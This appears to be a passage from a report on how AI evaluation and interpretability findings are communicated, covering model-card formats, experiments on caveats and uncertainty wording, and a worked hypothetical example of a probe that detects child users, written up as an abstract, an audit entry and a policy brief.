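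Adoption of a documentation format may depend more on incentives than on design. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) report in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that model cards and system cards have become fairly standard, while other formats have had limited use. The developers they interviewed gave low priority to disclosures about social impact unless these helped with product adoption or compliance.

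The best test on readers was of a format for describing a whole AI system. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed system, using either a card or a full report. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is good evidence that a short format can help people do a realistic task, but a better email may still contain conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

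Rao and colleagues tested their own design, a risk report drafted by software from existing model cards and records of real incidents. Of 50 developers, 74% preferred it to a standard model card. In a second study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models, and the new report led to more careful decisions.

| Format | Main contents | Use so far | Tests on readers | Main basis |
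|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Purpose, unsuitable uses, test scores | About 450,000 on Hugging Face in 2024 | Comparisons with newer designs | Judgement, with some later evidence |
| Saliency cards | Attributes of a saliency method | Example cards | Nine interviews | Judgement, with user feedback |
| STREAM | How developers ran and interpreted a dangerous-capability test | Template and worked examples | Consultation with 23 experts | Expert judgement |
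| EvalCards | Scores, prompting, languages, safety tests | Cards for three models | Recommended, not yet done | Literature review and judgement |
| Evaluation Cards | Scores, missing settings, source of each result, main caveat | Website covering 5,816 models | 12 interviews, with a larger study planned | Literature review, interviews and judgement |
| Impact Assessment Card | Purpose, benefits, risks and mitigations | Cards for four AI systems | Experiment with 235 people | Experimental evidence |

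### Do readers take any notice of caveats?

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, gave people short news stories adapted from real press releases. One story reported that extra testosterone reduces empathy. Some readers saw it with a general caveat that the scientists wanted more research before generalising. Others saw both the caveat and a specific reason for it, that the task was simple and did not capture every part of "mind reading".

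Readers then rated the researchers' confidence from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered the rating by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. Neither detectably changed how interesting people found the stories. In a mock newsroom, 29 journalism students were as willing to run press releases with caveats as those without.

Bott and colleagues also tried nonsense caveats, including one that began "One caveat to the findings" and continued with an irrelevant fact about brain activity. These lowered the rating by about six points. The researchers find this reassuring for writers whose caveats are too technical for their readers, but it also means that readers can notice a caveat without learning what it rules out. An official who sees "further research is needed" under a probe result may feel slightly less sure of it and still believe that the model knows how old its users are.

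People gave these ratings immediately after reading. The experiments did not test whether anyone remembered the caveats later or made different decisions because of them.

### Words or numbers?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its probability phrases fixed meanings and includes a table of them in each report. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study of how the public interprets these phrases, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

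One group saw the IPCC's sentences along with the table. Another saw the numbers inside the sentences, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and understood the phrases better. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that, overall, 27% of people interpreted the phrases as the IPCC intended, rising to 40% with the numbers added. Putting the number next to the word helps, but most people still got the meaning wrong.

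The same word can also mean different things to different organisations. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three official scales, in which "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% for the IPCC and 60–90% for NATO. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that the research literature consistently criticises using such words without numbers.

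A lack of complaints is weak evidence that policymakers understand the IPCC's likelihood terms, because someone who wrongly thinks "very likely" means 70% has no reason to complain. Some IPCC authors saw no need for a change. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote one, N. H. Ravindranath, who said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had raised a serious objection.

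Writers may worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that the effect on trust depends on how the uncertainty is expressed. In one experiment, 1,122 people read a figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement.

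When van der Bles and colleagues combined four online experiments, they found that giving a range with a number lowered trust in the number only slightly. In a further test with 1,531 readers of the *BBC News* website, the range had no detectable effect on trust. Writing "estimated" before a number also did little harm to trust, but readers did not seem to take the word as a sign of uncertainty.

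The same research suggests that printing a margin of error is not enough. When the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range, people did not see the number as noticeably more or less uncertain. A reader might therefore react to METR's range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 much as they would to a range of 11 to 13. Besides giving the range, the writer should state its consequence in words, for instance that it is too wide for planning staff numbers.

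Some results on trust are less encouraging. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes research in which 25% to 49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

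Lower trust is sometimes the right response. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explained biased models. Adding explicit values to the charts improved people's understanding and made them more likely to notice the bias. Their trust also fell slightly, which was appropriate because the models were biased.

### What belongs inside the claim

Caveats are easily lost when they are separate from the claim, as happened with the "homemaker" analogy and in the press-release trial. The IPCC study also found that putting numbers in the sentence worked better than putting them in a separate table. The claim itself should therefore contain six things.

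1. What the researchers measured, and on which version of the model. Azaria and Mitchell's title was about lying, which their probe did not measure, and the abstract in Gringras and Salahshoor's invented diagnosis study did not name the model.
2. The control result. Hewitt and Liang's large probe looked much less impressive next to its score on random labels.
3. The spread across reasonable settings. Other reasonable choices more than halved METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and gave Mahale contradictory claims about one model.
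4. The strongest conclusion that the evidence supports. If the researchers do not supply one that is short enough to repeat, readers will find their own, such as Gurnee and Tegmark's "world models" caption.
5. The nearest conclusion that the evidence does not support. A general warning about uncertainty would not stop people reading METR's hours as time an AI can work alone, but a sentence that names the mistake might.
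6. When the result expires. Thompson repeated a METR figure that was already out of date. A result should lapse when the developer changes the model or the researchers correct their analysis, and a fixed date helps readers who would not hear about either.

Experiments support parts of this list. Numbers inside a sentence improved understanding, and specific caveats had a larger effect than general ones. The choice of these six items is a judgement based on past mistakes, and the case for an expiry date rests entirely on judgement.

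### One probe finding, written three ways

Suppose a team has built a probe that predicts whether a user is under 18 from the activations of a chat model, Model M version 3.2. The team tests it on 1,000 new English conversations. The probe flags 440 of the 500 children and wrongly flags 40 of the 500 adults, so its accuracy is (440 + 460)/1,000, or 90%.

As a control, the team trains probes on 20 copies of the model with scrambled weights, and the best probe scores 81%. The team then tries 12 reasonable combinations of layer, probe type and training sample, which give accuracies from 84% to 91%. The original probe flags 95% of the children who are asking about homework but only 78% of the other children. The team has not tested whether the model uses the information.

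A bad abstract might read:

> We show that language models know when they are talking to a child. Our probe detects users' ages with 90% accuracy, opening the way to safer AI for young people.

A better one is longer, but a reader could copy any sentence from it without misleading anyone:

> We trained a linear probe on layer 20 of Model M, version 3.2, to predict whether the user in an English conversation was under 18. The probe was right for 90% of 1,000 new conversations, compared with 81% for the best of 20 probes on copies of the model with scrambled weights. Across 12 combinations of layer, probe and training sample, accuracy ranged from 84% to 91%. A probe can therefore predict users' age group more accurately from this model's activations than from those of the scrambled copies. We did not test whether the model uses this information, so our results do not show that it treats children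 differently. They apply only to version 3.2.

The auditor has a narrower question. The company wants to use the probe as an alarm that turns on child-safety settings, and the auditor must decide whether it is good enough to do that without other checks. A bad entry in the audit file would be:

> Age recognition: present (90% accuracy). Pass.

A better entry gives the rule as well as the result.

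| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under audit | The probe can turn on child-safety settings without other checks |
| System tested | Model M, version 3.2, layer 20, English conversations only |
| Rule, fixed before the test | Pass only if the probe beats all 20 scrambled copies, flags at least 95% of children and flags at most 5% of adults |
| Control | Met: 90% accuracy against 81% for the best scrambled copy |
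| Detection | Not met: flagged 88% of children and 8% of adults |
| Spread | Flagged 95% of children asking about homework, 78% of other children |
| Decision | Fail |
| Supported use | Choosing conversations for staff to check |
| Not supported | "The model recognises children" or "the model protects children" |
| Expires | When the company changes the model or the probe, and by 30 June 2027 at the latest |

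The spread in this entry differs from the one in the abstract because the claim is different. The company will use one particular probe, so the auditor needs to know how that probe performs on different kinds of conversation more than how other probes might have performed. The margin of error on the 88% is about three percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the failure.

The thresholds are invented. A real regulator would have to choose them by weighing the harm of missing a child against the harm of restricting an adult, and should do so before anyone sees the results. This probe would have passed a rule that required only 90% accuracy. The control matters too, because without one a result can meet the pass mark even if it has nothing to do with what the model learned, as with Mahale's filability rule.

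An official may have time for only four sentences. A bad brief would be:

> New research shows that the company's AI knows when it is talking to a child. The system is 90% accurate. As with all research, there are limitations and further work is needed. The company is therefore well placed to meet the new child-safety rules.

The third sentence is a caveat, but it would be true of almost any study and does not correct the other three. A better brief starts with the decision:

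> This detector can help staff choose conversations to check, but the company should not rely on it alone to protect children. In an English-language test of version 3.2, it missed 12 of every 100 children, or 22 of every 100 when the subject was not homework, and wrongly flagged 8 of every 100 adults. It did better than detectors built on scrambled copies of the AI, but the test does not show that the AI itself recognises children or treats them differently. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, and by 30 June 2027 at the latest.

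The brief uses counts out of 100 because, according to research that Bogucka and colleagues cite, people who are less comfortable with numbers understand frequencies better than percentages.

If staff are going to check the flagged conversations, the official also needs to know how many users are children. Suppose children account for 500 of every 10,000 conversations. The probe would correctly flag 440 of those 500, but it would also flag 8% of the other 9,500, which is 760. Only 440 of the 1,200 flags, or 37%, would be right. The 90% accuracy figure doesn't reflect this, because half of the conversations in the test were with children.

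### Questions to ask before relying on a finding

A recipient can check most of the package without any technical training by asking the person who supplied it:

- Is the model in the test the same version that the decision is about, and did the researchers test it on similar users and in the same language?
- What did the same method score where there was nothing to find?
- How many settings did the researchers try, and what was the worst result?
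- Did they change the thing they say matters and see whether the model's behaviour changed?
- Would the report have read differently if its evidence had come from another case? The wrong-case control in Yoo's study suggests that the answer may be no.
- Who chose the pass mark, and had they already seen the results?
- Has anyone except the developer reported the same result?
- Which conclusion would the researchers be unhappy to see in the final document?
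- What would make the result out of date, and who would tell the recipient?

The question about other sources is often hard to answer. In the data Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected, only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold about half the time.

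### Do too many caveats bury the message?

Bogucka and colleagues cite a test by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found long model cards harder to understand than short ones, although the short ones slightly lowered their trust in the AI. Bott and colleagues found that caveats did not make stories less interesting, but each story had only one short caveat, so the result may not apply to a list of ten.

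A limit belongs in the claim if the reader might decide differently after learning of it. The age probe's poor results outside homework meet that test, because a company might otherwise use the probe in a games chatbot. Details of the software the team used to train the probe probably don't, and can go in a linked technical report. A caveat may be important to one reader and useless to another, which is a good reason for separate versions like the two views on the Evaluation Cards website.

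### Do disclaimers protect authors more than readers?

Many caveats seem to help the writer without informing the reader. A developer that copies a risk section from another model's card can say it warned users, even if they learn nothing about this model from the warning. The nonsense caveats in Bott and colleagues' experiments made researchers seem more cautious but gave readers no useful information. An author who adds "further research is needed" may benefit in the same way.

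Specific warnings can be risky for the company that writes them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies not to put potential hazards in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. The paper concludes that companies will tend to suppress such records unless the law requires them, and that voluntary disclosures may be selective.

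Rewriting the template will not solve this problem. A regulator could require a separate field stating the unsupported conclusion closest to the finding, and reject any answer that would apply equally well to every other model. It would reject "Results may vary" but accept "This test does not show that the model treats children differently," because it names a mistake that readers of this particular result are likely to make.

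### Can demands for certainty excuse inaction?

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have often used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". A developer could likewise cite the caveats in a careful audit report as proof that nobody knows enough to regulate.

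"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. The paper argues that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. Its 15 suggestions include registering the most advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and requiring independent risk assessments. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions it examined had fully adopted a requirement for independent risk assessments.

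The historical argument relies on tobacco and fossil fuels, where the people who asked for more evidence turned out to be wrong, so it does not show how often early warnings are mistaken. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that supporters of evidence-based policy vary, and warn against judging them all from a few quotations. But the distinction between the two kinds of rule is useful even if most calls for evidence are sincere, because a requirement to run and publish a test does much less damage than a ban if the fears prove unfounded.

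A package can also state what should happen while the uncertainty lasts, so that its caveats are harder to use as an excuse for delay. The audit entry for the age probe rules out one safeguard, but it is not a reason to postpone protecting children. The regulator could require the company to use another method, such as applying the child-safety settings to every user until a detector passes.
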